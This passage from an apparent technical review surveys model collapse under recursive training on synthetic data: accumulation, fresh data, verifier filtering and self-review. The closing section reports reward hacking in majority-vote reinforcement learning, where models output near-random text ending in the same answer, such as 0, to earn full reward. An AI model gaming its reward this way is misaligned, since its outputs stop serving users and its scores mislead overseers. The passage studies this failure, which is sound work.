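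The two groups mostly measure different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error stays below a ceiling over generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. A loop can keep error below a ceiling even when adding data doesn't reduce it. In the regression example, the twentieth model under accumulation has 20 times as much data as the first model and 1.6 times its error. If all that data had been human-made, its error would have been about one twentieth of the first model's.

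They also make different assumptions about where the synthetic data come from. In the accumulation loop, larger batches improve every model, including the ones that write the next batches, so the flaws in the synthetic data shrink as the data grow. Dohmatob and colleagues assume the flaws stay constant. Their assumption seems closer to the web, where a page that GPT-3.5 wrote in 2023 keeps its mistakes however much text later developers collect. A developer that regenerates its synthetic data with its latest model is closer to the accumulation loop.

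### A steady supply of fresh data

In the cases so far, the stock of human-made data was fixed at the start of the loop. Developers can also add new human-made data in every generation. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines loops with and without these additions.

Without human-made data, the bell-curve loop loses information as its mean drifts and its variance shrinks, and the paper shows that the two contribute equally. A standard measure of the loss is how much lower the log-probability of original data is, on average, under the fitted curve than under the true one. For a fit to n points, errors in the mean and in the variance each add about 1/(2n) to this measure, so a loop that has to estimate both degrades twice as fast as one where the variance is known.

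This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues, who attributed the growing squared distance in the same loop to the mean alone. Unlike squared distance, log-probability penalises narrowing severely, because a curve that is too narrow assigns ordinary data a probability close to zero.

The paper also proves that no other way of estimating the curve can fundamentally beat this rate. Each generation amounts to a lossy compression of the one before, like a photograph saved repeatedly in a format that discards detail. The paper concludes that collapse is unavoidable without outside intervention. It studies mixing human-made data into every generation, and compares a constant share with one that gradually declines. The declining share always fails in the long run. In the bell-curve model, the constant share also works better when both use the same total amount of human-made data.

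The example of estimating an average shows why. If a share α of each training set is fresh human-made data and the latest model writes the rest, only 1 − α of the previous model's error carries over. Suppose the share is 1/n in generation n, so that it falls from 100% to 5% by generation 20. The squared error is then about 7 times the first model's and still growing. If the same amount of human-made data is spread evenly over the 20 generations, the share stays at 18% and the squared error levels off at about 3 times the first model's.

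The original share also falls as 1/n under accumulation, yet there the error stays below 1.64 because the other 95% of the training data comes mostly from older models. In the declining mixture, that 95% all comes from the latest model, which has inherited every earlier error. Synthetic data from early in a loop are therefore useful, because they record what the models were like before they drifted.

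Synthetic data can also improve accuracy when fresh human-made data keep arriving. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) analyses loops in which each generation gets equal amounts of both and the developer can weight them differently. The best weighting is related to the golden ratio. For estimating an average, it puts about 62% of the weight on the human-made data, which makes the long-run squared error 38% lower than using only the newest human-made batch. Equal weights lower the error by 33%. The synthetic batch helps because it summarises human-made data from earlier rounds. This benefit applies only if the developer has thrown those earlier data away, and keeping them would be better.

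### Fresh data in diffusion models

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, extend this kind of analysis to the models behind most image generators. A diffusion model learns, for every level of noise, in which direction to nudge a noisy image to make it more probable. Errors in those directions lead to errors in the finished images. If a share α of the training data in each round is fresh, an error from m rounds ago counts for only

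(1 − α)²ᵐ

of its original size in the total divergence from the true distribution. At 10% fresh data, 12% of an error remains after ten rounds. At 50%, about a millionth remains.

The table applies this to a loop in which every round adds an error of size 1. The estimated average follows the same formula.

| Fresh share in each round | Part of an error left after one round | Long-run total error |
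|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 50 |
| 10% | 81% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.01 |

These figures show no threshold. Raising the share of fresh data from 1% to 10% removes most of the accumulated error, and raising it from 50% to 90% removes very little, though neither change improves the model's accuracy within a single round. Khelifa and colleagues prove both an upper bound and a lower bound, which they believe is new even for ordinary diffusion models. If each round adds at least some minimum error, the total can't fall to zero, whatever the share of fresh data.

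In one experiment, researchers ran a diffusion model for 20 rounds on a mixture of ten-dimensional bell curves. At 10% fresh data, the generated points spread out until the clusters dispersed. At 50% the clusters blurred but kept their structure, and at 90% they stayed stable. Results were similar on a set of small clothing images. Too little fresh data made the diffusion loop's outputs more scattered, whereas the bell-curve loop's outputs become narrower.

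The theory applies when the errors in each round are small. The number of training examples needed to make them small may grow exponentially with the dimension of the data, although real images probably need far fewer. Khelifa and colleagues also leave out some errors that arise when the model generates images. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examines truncation, a practical shortcut in which the generator stops slightly before it has removed all the noise. Truncation alone makes a loop drift steadily away from the true distribution, so a developer with a perfectly trained network could still need fresh data.

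### One outside data point

The smallest amount of outside data that anyone has proposed for preventing collapse is a single data point. King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that this is enough "in all cases", but the underlying study, published in *Physical Review Letters* the same year, has narrower conclusions.

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, the preprint of that study, analyse exponential families. These are distributions defined by a fixed list of features and a weight for each feature:

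f(s) = exp(θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …) / Z

The φs measure features of an outcome s, the θs are the weights the model learns, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This class includes bell curves, the Poisson distribution (which describes counts of random events) and the Ising model (in which many two-way switches influence one another), but not large language models.

Such a model loses variety in the same way as the vocabulary that shrinks to a single word when it trains only on its own output by maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the data most probable. Each feature's average drifts at random until the model's output no longer varies in that feature. Models with more weights lose variety faster.

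Adding one outside data point in every round can keep the loop stable, though adding one only once is not enough. Surprisingly, one point per round works however many synthetic examples surround it. With M synthetic examples per round, the variance of each random step and the pull of the outside point both shrink in proportion to 1/M, so the balance between them stays the same as M grows.

A loop that avoids collapse in this way can still be very inaccurate. Jangjoo and colleagues' long-run formula implies that, with m outside points per round, the model's estimates vary about as much as a one-time estimate from 2m points would. For the mean of a bell curve with m = 1, the typical error is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, even if every round also includes a million synthetic examples. With 1,000 outside points per round, it falls to about 0.02. When synthetic data vastly outnumber human-made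 data, accuracy in this analysis depends on the number of human-made examples in each round and hardly at all on their share of the data.

A prior can sometimes replace the outside data. A prior is a preference for certain weights that the developer builds into training. Many common forms of regularisation, which discourage extreme weights, amount to one. In the Ising model, a prior that favoured moderate weights prevented collapse without any outside data. In the Poisson example, the prior tested did not prevent collapse, and the model ended up predicting zero events forever, but a little outside data did prevent it. According to the paper, the outcome therefore depends on the model, the prior and the source of the outside data. A prior that prevents collapse also pulls the model toward the developer's assumptions, which may be wrong.

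These results suggest that a loop needs outside information, but not necessarily repeated human intervention. An archived measurement could serve as the outside point, and somebody has to choose a prior only once. Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise finds that a loop has two possible long-run behaviours, depending on whether any outside source contributes samples, "howsoever minor". Jangjoo and colleagues caution that neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and behave very differently. According to King's College London, the team has seen a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and hopes to test larger networks.

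### Number, share and kind

Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 2B on combinations of 128 to 12,000 original examples and up to 40,000 synthetic ones to test whether the number or the share of original examples matters more. Both mattered, but taken separately, the number of original examples explained 59% of the variation in error and their share explained 34%, after the researchers rescaled each measure to fit the data.

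A small amount of synthetic data reduced the error when there were 1,024 original examples or fewer, but synthetic data almost always increased it when there were more. In some cases, removing all the synthetic examples produced a better model than doubling the number of original ones. The 1,024 figure is unlikely to be a general threshold, because the experiment covered one round of fine-tuning on one dataset and used unfiltered synthetic data, which is harsher than normal practice.

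The best evidence at a larger scale comes from *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which compared human-written web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two across more than 1,000 language models. Some of the synthetic text was existing web pages rephrased by a model, and some was new passages that a model wrote in the style of a textbook. Mixtures with rephrased text did no worse than web text alone at any foreseeable scale, and often did better. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Textbook-style text often made the models worse, even when most of the mixture was human-written.

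These findings count against a broad reading of *Strong Model Collapse*, on which any amount of synthetic text would hold back a large model. They don't refute the theorem, since there may be a floor below the errors the researchers could measure. The researchers also didn't train a second model on the first one's output, so a 30% share of synthetic text that is harmless in one round could still do damage over ten.

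The difference between rephrased pages and generated textbook passages probably comes from how much outside information each contains. A rephrased page keeps much of the content of a human-written original, while a textbook passage draws mainly on what the generating model already knows. Two datasets with the same synthetic share can therefore contain very different amounts of human-made information. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a loop's stability also depends on the model's architecture, so a ratio that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

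## Filtering generated data with an outside verifier

Outside information can also enter a loop through decisions about which outputs to keep. The model generates many candidates, an outside verifier accepts some of them, and the developer trains the next model on those. The verifier can be a person, a program or another model, as long as it applies a standard the trained model doesn't control. The loop then isn't closed, even if all the training data is synthetic.

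### Reweighting the model's output

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, represent the verifier by the probability that it accepts a given output. If the model produces output x with probability p(x) and the verifier accepts it with probability a(x), the accepted outputs have the distribution

q(x) = p(x) · a(x) / Σᵧ p(y) · a(y)

The sum runs over all possible outputs y and equals the overall acceptance rate. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

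Suppose a model solves a maths problem correctly 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Correct solutions then make up 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, of the accepted data. If the next model trains on this data and solves the problem correctly exactly 69% of the time, correct solutions will make up 95% of its output that passes the same filter.

In an unfiltered loop, each new sample contains what the model already represents plus random noise. Filtering adds information because the acceptance rule a(x) depends on a fact outside the model, such as whether a program ran. Lowering the temperature also reweights the output, but it uses only the model's own probabilities and so adds no outside information.

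Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that a model can often produce the right answer without being able to identify it. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its single best guess was within 1% of the true answer for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%. A program that computes eigenvalues can check which candidates are right.

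For the other 40% of matrices, none of the 50 candidates was right, so choosing among them could not have helped. The formula has the same limit. Where p(x) is zero, q(x) is also zero, so no verifier can bring back a word that the model no longer produces.

If each model learns the accepted distribution exactly, k rounds with the same verifier multiply the original probabilities by a(x)ᵏ. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses a similar formula to choose among answers when a model is in use, and treats the exponent as a measure of trust in the verifier. A higher exponent makes a good verifier more useful but also amplifies its errors. In a training loop, the exponent increases by one each round, even if no one has decided to trust the verifier more.

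### One round of filtering

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out how filtering affects accuracy in linear regression. In their simplest case, the model estimates a single number. It first averages n₀ real measurements, which are scattered around the true value in a bell curve of known variance σ². It then generates synthetic measurements around that average. The verifier accepts those that fall inside a fixed interval, and the average of the n₁ accepted values becomes the new estimate. The middle of the interval acts as the verifier's own estimate of the true value, although the verifier only answers yes or no to each measurement.

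The expected squared error after this round has three parts. Leaving out a small cross term, it is approximately

σ² · (v/n₁ + v²/n₀ + b²)

Here v is the fraction of the bell curve's variance that remains after the interval cuts off its ends, and b is how far the cut shifts the average, in standard deviations. The first part, synthetic variance, is noise from averaging a finite number of accepted values, and more synthetic data reduces it. The second, verification variance, is the remaining random error from the original measurements, which filtering reduces because v is less than 1. The third, verification bias, is a systematic shift toward the verifier's belief, and no amount of synthetic data removes it.

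The table shows the results for 100 original measurements, unlimited synthetic data, and an interval of one standard deviation on either side of the verifier's belief. Distances are in standard deviations, and the squared error before filtering is 0.010.

| Error in the verifier's belief | Squared error after one round | Squared error after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
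| 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.040 |

With 100 measurements, the original estimate is typically off by 0.1. A verifier that is off by the same amount still helps in the first round, because the new estimate combines two imperfect ones with unrelated errors, but that benefit disappears after many rounds.

### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi and colleagues prove that, under repeated filtering, the estimate moves toward the verifier's belief and away from wherever it started. For a single number the bound is

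E[(estimate after k rounds − belief)²] ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E[(first estimate − belief)²] + sampling noise

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The noise disappears in the long run if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier brings the estimate to the belief faster but doesn't change the destination. Without a verifier ρ would equal 1, and the estimate would wander like the mean of the unfiltered bell curve.

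Suppose the truth is 0, the first estimate is −0.2 and the verifier's belief is 0.3. If each round keeps 70% of the gap between estimate and belief, and there is no noise, the estimates run

−0.2, −0.05, 0.055, 0.129, 0.180, 0.216, … → 0.3

The first round removes three quarters of the error, but by the fifth the estimate is further from the truth than it was at the start. The final error is 1.5 times the original. A filter can do this without looking severe. With a standard deviation of 1, an interval of about 1.8 on either side of the belief rejects only about one output in ten and keeps roughly 70% of the gap.

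Stopping after the first or second round would avoid most of the harm, but the developer would need an independent measurement of the truth to know when to stop. The verifier can't supply it, since by its standard every round is an improvement.

A verifier with only one limit is worse. Yi and colleagues show that if it rejects values that are too high but none that are too low, the estimate never settles and eventually falls below any given number. By the same logic, a filter that rejected summaries only for being too long would keep making them shorter.

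Even a perfect verifier can only select from what the model generates. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analyse a verifier that knows the true answers and accepts outputs within a set distance of them. When the model's errors are large compared with the random variation in its outputs, the verifier mostly accepts examples the model already gets right, and retraining on those changes little. Tightening the standard can even raise the error when the developer updates only some of the model's parameters, partly because fewer examples pass. Over repeated rounds of full retraining, the initial error shrinks by a constant factor per round if the standard is tight enough relative to the variation. More varied output can therefore help a strictly filtered loop, though it would damage an unfiltered one.

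### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator that had learned handwritten digits from only 500 real images. In each round, the generator produced new digits, a second network scored how real they looked, and the researchers kept the top 10% for each numeral. Selecting within each numeral kept the easiest numerals from dominating the training set.

They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the average and spread of those features between real and generated pictures. A lower FID is better. After 40 rounds, the best filtered model had an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the digits degraded badly.

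The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 images, 120 times as many as the generator started with. Its accept and reject decisions passed some of the information in those images to the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and the weakest led to an early plateau or a decline. When the generator also started from all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved on the starting model. These results fit well with the theory that the generator improves by gaining information that the verifier has and it lacks.

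The filtered digits did less well on a second measure, which estimates how improbable unseen real digits are under the model. This measure gets worse when the model leaves out some ways of writing digits. In 50-round runs, it improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, even as FID kept improving. It ended at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the verifier, which selects realistic-looking digits but has no way to preserve variety.

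They also tested SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on summarising news articles. They first trained it on an eighth of a set of articles with human-written summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Its score on unseen articles rose and then levelled off, while the score of an unfiltered loop hovered around its starting value. The verifier had the reference summaries, so a developer who also had them could have trained on them directly. The test shows that rankings alone can carry information from human-written text into a loop, but it provides little evidence of how well a verifier would work without reference summaries.

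### Rounds of constant size

Yang and colleagues asked how many accepted examples each round should use. Many developers keep this number, n, constant. The researchers prove that the model's average score then has at least a one in four chance of staying below the best possible score by an amount proportional to 1/√n. This happens because each round adds new sampling noise, which never fades if n is constant.

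In their bell-curve example, each round pulls the model toward the verifier's standard and shrinks the errors left by earlier rounds. Noise from an early round therefore hardly affects the final model, while noise from the last round remains in full. This makes it best to divide a fixed budget so that early rounds use few accepted examples and later rounds use more. If 70% of the distance to the verifier's standard remains after each round, the number of accepted examples should rise by about 43% per round, and the tenth round should use around 25 times as many as the first.

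Yang and colleagues then trained a diffusion model to remove noise from images of digits. The closer an output was to the clean original, the more likely they were to keep it. With rounds of constant size, the model improved, reached a plateau and then declined, which they attributed to overfitting. Their theorem predicts the plateau but not the decline, so the experiment only partly supports it.

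In a more realistic test, the language model Llama-3-8B wrote solutions to school maths problems, and the filter kept those with the correct final answer. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose from 35% to 42% with the best schedule that used the same number of examples each round, and to 47% when the number doubled each round. On easier and harder problems, the two schedules differed by about two percentage points.

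Yang and colleagues measure success by the verifier's standard. As the rounds grow, the model moves closer to that standard, including any bias in it.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Feng and colleagues derive a simple condition for how good an imperfect verifier has to be. In their model each example has one of two labels, and the generator gets a share p of them wrong. The verifier accepts correct examples with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the next model learns the right rule if correct examples outnumber wrong ones after filtering, that is, if (1 − p)φ > pψ. Rearranged, the generator's error rate must stay below the breakdown point

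p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 75%. The next model is perfectly accurate if the share of wrong examples in the generated data is below that point, and learns the exact opposite of the truth if the share is above it.

On real tasks, accuracy changes more gradually with verifier quality. In the eigenvalue experiment, a model trained on 10 million unfiltered synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, while a perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. A model trained on filtered data overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that lets through just over half of the wrong answers. The generator was wrong about 80% of the time, so the formula would have required a better verifier. A weaker one probably sufficed because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another,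 whereas with two labels all wrong examples push the model in the same direction.

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a strict and a lenient program to verify complete small video games written by a 14-billion-parameter model. The strict program accepted a game only if it launched in the game engine without errors. In each round, they started again from the same base model and trained it on 111 reference games plus the accepted ones. On kinds of games the model had not trained on, the share that launched rose from 8.8% to 42.2% in three rounds.

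The lenient check only opened and closed the project. It accepted 887 of 888 candidates, but only 73 of those would have passed the strict check. With the same number of accepted games, one round under the strict check raised the launch rate to 13.6%, while one under the lenient check left it at 8.6%.

A second experiment, on programming problems, tested the effects of accepting wrong programs and rejecting correct ones separately. When every accepted program was correct, training raised the model's success rate by 7.4 percentage points. The gain was 1.6 points smaller when a quarter of the accepted programs were wrong, and it fell to 3.6 points when half were wrong. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem did not measurably reduce the gain, as long as enough remained to fill the training set.

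This makes wrong rejections look almost harmless, but the researchers kept the number of training examples for each problem the same. A real verifier may reject correct answers mainly when the problem is hard or the notation is unusual, and such answers would then become rare in the training data.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes filtering as removing only the errors a verifier can detect. If 30% of a model's outputs are wrong and the verifier accepts all the correct ones and a fifth of the wrong ones, about 8% of the accepted data are wrong. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same output, a developer who uses it to check the accepted data again will find no errors.

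The video games may show the same effect. Zhou and colleagues also had a model judge whether each game followed its written brief, but didn't use the verdicts in training. Games that launched and followed the brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 candidates, so the strict check produced better games. But the number that launched rose faster, so by these figures the share of launching games that followed the brief fell from 57% to 34%.

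### A standard that is too narrow

A verifier can apply its own standard correctly and still speed up collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* considers organisations such as hospitals and banks that can't pool their data and have to judge synthetic records against their own small collections. A hospital that has never treated a rare disease may reject accurate records of it because they don't resemble those of its own patients.

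The paper models this as a bell-curve loop in which each round keeps only the outputs closest to a fixed target. Accumulating all earlier data stabilises the unfiltered loop but does not prevent collapse here. The average moves to the target and the variance goes to zero, though more slowly than when new data replace the old.

How much variance is lost depends heavily on whether the verifier accepts a fixed share of the outputs or everything within a fixed interval. If the target is already at the centre of the bell curve and each round keeps the closest half of the outputs, the accepted data have only 14% of the previous variance. The next round again keeps only the closest half, now from a narrower curve. With a fixed interval, the verifier rejects fewer outputs as the curve narrows. Yi and colleagues couldn't detect this loss of variance because their estimates held the width of the bell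 curve constant.

The paper's partial remedy is for several organisations to compute a shared reference without exchanging raw records. In its experiments, this reduced the loss of variety. Drawing on more people's data made the verifier broader, and nobody had to review individual outputs.

### People, programs and stronger models

No type of verifier is best for every task. The most accurate ones can check very little, and those that can check almost anything are expensive or biased.

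| Verifier | What it can check | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Almost anything, including usefulness and tone | Time and pay for every item | Mistakes and shared tastes |
| Answer-matching program | Final answers with a known reference | Writing the references | Rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar form |
| Compiler, launch check or unit tests | Whether code builds, runs or passes chosen cases | One run per candidate, plus writing tests | Accepts faults that the check doesn't cover |
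| Proof checker | Whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement | Translating the problem into formal language | Accepts a proof of the wrong statement |
| Stronger model | Almost anything expressible as text or images | One or more model runs per candidate | Often accepts too much |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiers in reinforcement learning, provides much of the evidence on verifiers' error rates. Most of the rates come from fixed sets of outputs, so they also apply to filtering, but they may be too low for a model that changes from round to round.

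In one cited study, an answer-matching program tested on a standard set of maths problems rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. For a model that is right 20% of the time, the reweighting formula implies that 100% of the answers accepted by the program are correct, compared with only 38% of those accepted by the judge. Other judges are stricter. One reward model in the survey accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones.

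The program's errors are mostly about form, such as treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. They become more serious outside mathematics. On general science questions, such programs accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. One remedy is to have a small model re-examine the answers that the program rejects. In reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy by nearly three percentage points and made each training step 6% longer, although nobody reported how many wrong answers the small model let through.

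Unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, tend to err in the other direction by passing faulty code. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a faulty repair that passed the tests. The attacker searched for such repairs deliberately, so faulty code from ordinary generation would pass less often. When language models wrote the tests, 62% were defective and rejected even the reference repair. A strict check also requires the model to generate more. At the start of the video-game experiment, the model had to write about 12 games for every one that launched.

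A proof checker such as Lean is the most reliable kind of verifier within its domain, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of five benchmarks that found thousands of problems, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. A correct proof of a badly translated statement would enter the training data as a success.

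Models can judge essays, summaries and pictures, but superficial features are more of a problem there because no exact test exists. Zhou and colleagues found that when randomly chosen pictures replaced plain coloured rectangles in a game, with its code unchanged, the official model judge of their video-game benchmark gave an art score 1.8 times as high. Adding judges helps less than it might seem because they make similar mistakes. In one study, nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

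A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarise news articles, then tested several ways of selecting summaries for training. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but selecting the summaries that Llama-3 rated most probable worked about as well as choosing at random. Selecting by Llama-2's own ratings worked better, partly because it favoured examples that were easy to learn, and the pool also contained articles that Llama-2 had not trained on. Selecting by comparison with human-written summaries worked best. The top eighth of the synthetic summaries, chosen this way, trained a better model than the full set of human-written summaries.

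The result also depends on how the stronger model makes its choices, since rating an output's probability isn't the same as judging its quality. Feng and colleagues recommend estimating p* before training, using a sample with known answers. In their tests, this estimate predicted how the verifiers ranked. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) raises the further problem that a reviewing model may share the errors of the model it reviews if the two are similar.

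People can notice faults that nobody thought to test for and can decide that the standard itself is wrong. But they are too slow to read millions of candidates, and their preferences can narrow a model's output even when each choice is reasonable. Much of their influence on filtered loops therefore comes from writing the reference answers and tests that a program then applies. Errors in these affect every later round. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, were wrong, as were about 20% of the labels in a large collection of graded mathematical reasoning.

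## Loops in which a model reviews or rewards its own output

Outside verifiers are expensive, and many tasks don't have one. Having the model judge its own output is cheaper. Its judgements can select training examples, which is self-review, or serve as the reward signal in reinforcement learning. People may still supply the prompts, but the judgements add no information from outside the loop.

### When self-review changes nothing

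Song, Cai and Zhao, in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, give a short proof that self-review can have no effect at all. It starts from the reweighting formula for filtered data. Suppose the acceptance probability a(x) has the same value κ for everything the model is likely to write for a given prompt. The accepted outputs then have the distribution

q(x) = p(x) · κ / Σᵧ p(y) · κ = p(x)

because κ cancels and the probabilities p(y) add up to 1. The next model learns exactly what it would have learned without any review. The size of κ makes no difference, so a reviewer that rejects 19 outputs in 20 at random is as useless as one that accepts everything.

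Real models score some of their outputs higher than others, but filtering by these scores helps very little if correct outputs score only slightly higher than wrong ones. For example, if a model solves a problem 20% of the time and accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 80% of its wrong ones, correct solutions make up only 22% of the accepted data. If the score is the model's own probability for the output, the filter favours typical outputs and narrows the distribution, much as sampling at a low temperature does.

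The paper also gives a condition under which self-review can work well. The model's acceptance probabilities must never differ by more than ε from those of a fixed outside reviewer, who accepts at least a share z of the outputs. The absolute differences between the two accepted distributions then sum to at most 2ε/z, which means that at most a share ε/z of the accepted data differs. With ε = 0.05 and z = 0.5, that is a tenth of the data. If the model deteriorates until the outside reviewer would accept only a tenth of its outputs, the same ε allows half of the data to differ. Self-review therefore needs to become more accurate as the model gets worse, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

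### Four code models over five rounds

Song and colleagues tested this on four open models that write code, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs from a fixed set of prompts, a review policy selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. In the main comparison, the researchers added no human-written programs after the start.

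One policy accepted everything. Two used fixed outside checks, one accepting any program that Python could compile and the other rejecting programs that were very short or repetitive. In each of the last two, the model wrote 20,000 programs, reviewed them itself, and kept a quarter. One policy kept the programs to which the model gave the highest probability per token, and the other kept those for which it most strongly preferred the label "good" to "bad".

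The table gives the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python tasks with tests.

| Model | Start | No review | Compile check | Length and repetition check | Own probability | Own "good" or "bad" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 0.274 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 0.372 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
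| Code Llama, 7B | 0.287 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.159 |

All five policies left every model well below its starting score. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 0.238 to below 0.01 under every policy.

The paper concludes that stable loops need outside verification rather than self-review. Its clearest evidence is the quality of the selected data. In the fifth round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 33.4% of the programs ran when there was no review, and 89.8% ran when a compile check selected them. When the model judged its own programs, it rejected three quarters of the candidates, yet only 32.0% of those it kept ran.

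The test scores don't support the conclusion nearly as well. Self-review by verdict had the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, and the compile check did for the fourth. On MBPP+, another set of basic Python problems, self-review by verdict was never the best policy and did worse than no review for three models. But for StarCoder2 and Code Llama, no review beat both outside checks on that test too.

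Weak outside checks were part of the problem. They were automatic, and no person reviewed any code, although the paper calls them "human-style". None of the policies in the main comparison tested whether programs gave correct answers. Even the figures for code that ran seem too high. In a separate breakdown of 500 programs after ten rounds with the compile check, 89.4% counted as passing, but only 11.4% finished without an error. The other 78.0% stopped because a software library was missing.

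The differences between policies are also small compared with the noise. For Qwen2.5-Coder, scores of 0.098 and 0.122 correspond to 16 and 20 problems solved, and the researchers ran each setting only once. In another test, they reversed some of the compile check's decisions at random. The final HumanEval score was 23% of the starting score with no reversals, 4% with one decision in 20 reversed, and 26% with one in five reversed. A filter shouldn't improve when a fifth of its decisions are reversed, so a gap of a few problems is weak evidence that one policy is better than another.

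Much of the damage also occurred in the first round, before any degraded model had written training data. In that round, Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 0.372 to 0.262 without review, and to 0.122 with the compile check. The fine-tuning procedure may have caused some of this drop. Adding 250 fresh, verified programs per round, 5% of the training data, didn't help either.

In the experiment, neither self-review nor a syntax check could keep these loops stable. The results don't establish which is better, and a comparison with real unit tests or human reviewers would be more informative.

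### Majority votes as rewards

A common way to do reinforcement learning without reference answers is to reward a model's answers for agreeing with each other. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, write 32 solutions to each problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct, gave each solution a reward of 1 if it ended in that answer and 0 otherwise, and trained the model on those rewards.

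Training a model on its own most common answer can work because that answer is right more often than a single attempt. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters the other 60% over many wrong ones, its most common answer across 32 attempts will almost always be right. Training on that answer teaches the model to give it in one attempt.

At first, the method did about as well as training on true answers. On two of three training sets, it matched the best scores of ordinary reinforcement learning on competition problems that the model hadn't trained on, roughly doubling the original model's accuracy. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, with about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training continued for more than two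 passes through the data.

The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

### How the reward rises while accuracy falls

When a model is rewarded for agreement among its own answers, the easiest way to get full agreement is to always give the same answer. A model that is right 40% of the time, with its other answers scattered, earns an average reward of about 0.4. A model that gives the answer 0 to every question is almost always wrong but earns a reward of 1.0.

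*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that, after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. The model also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Each response received the full reward because all the other responses to its question also ended in 0.

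He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how votes reinforce themselves on a single problem. If the majority answer currently has probability p, the best possible response to one round of rewards is to raise it to

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

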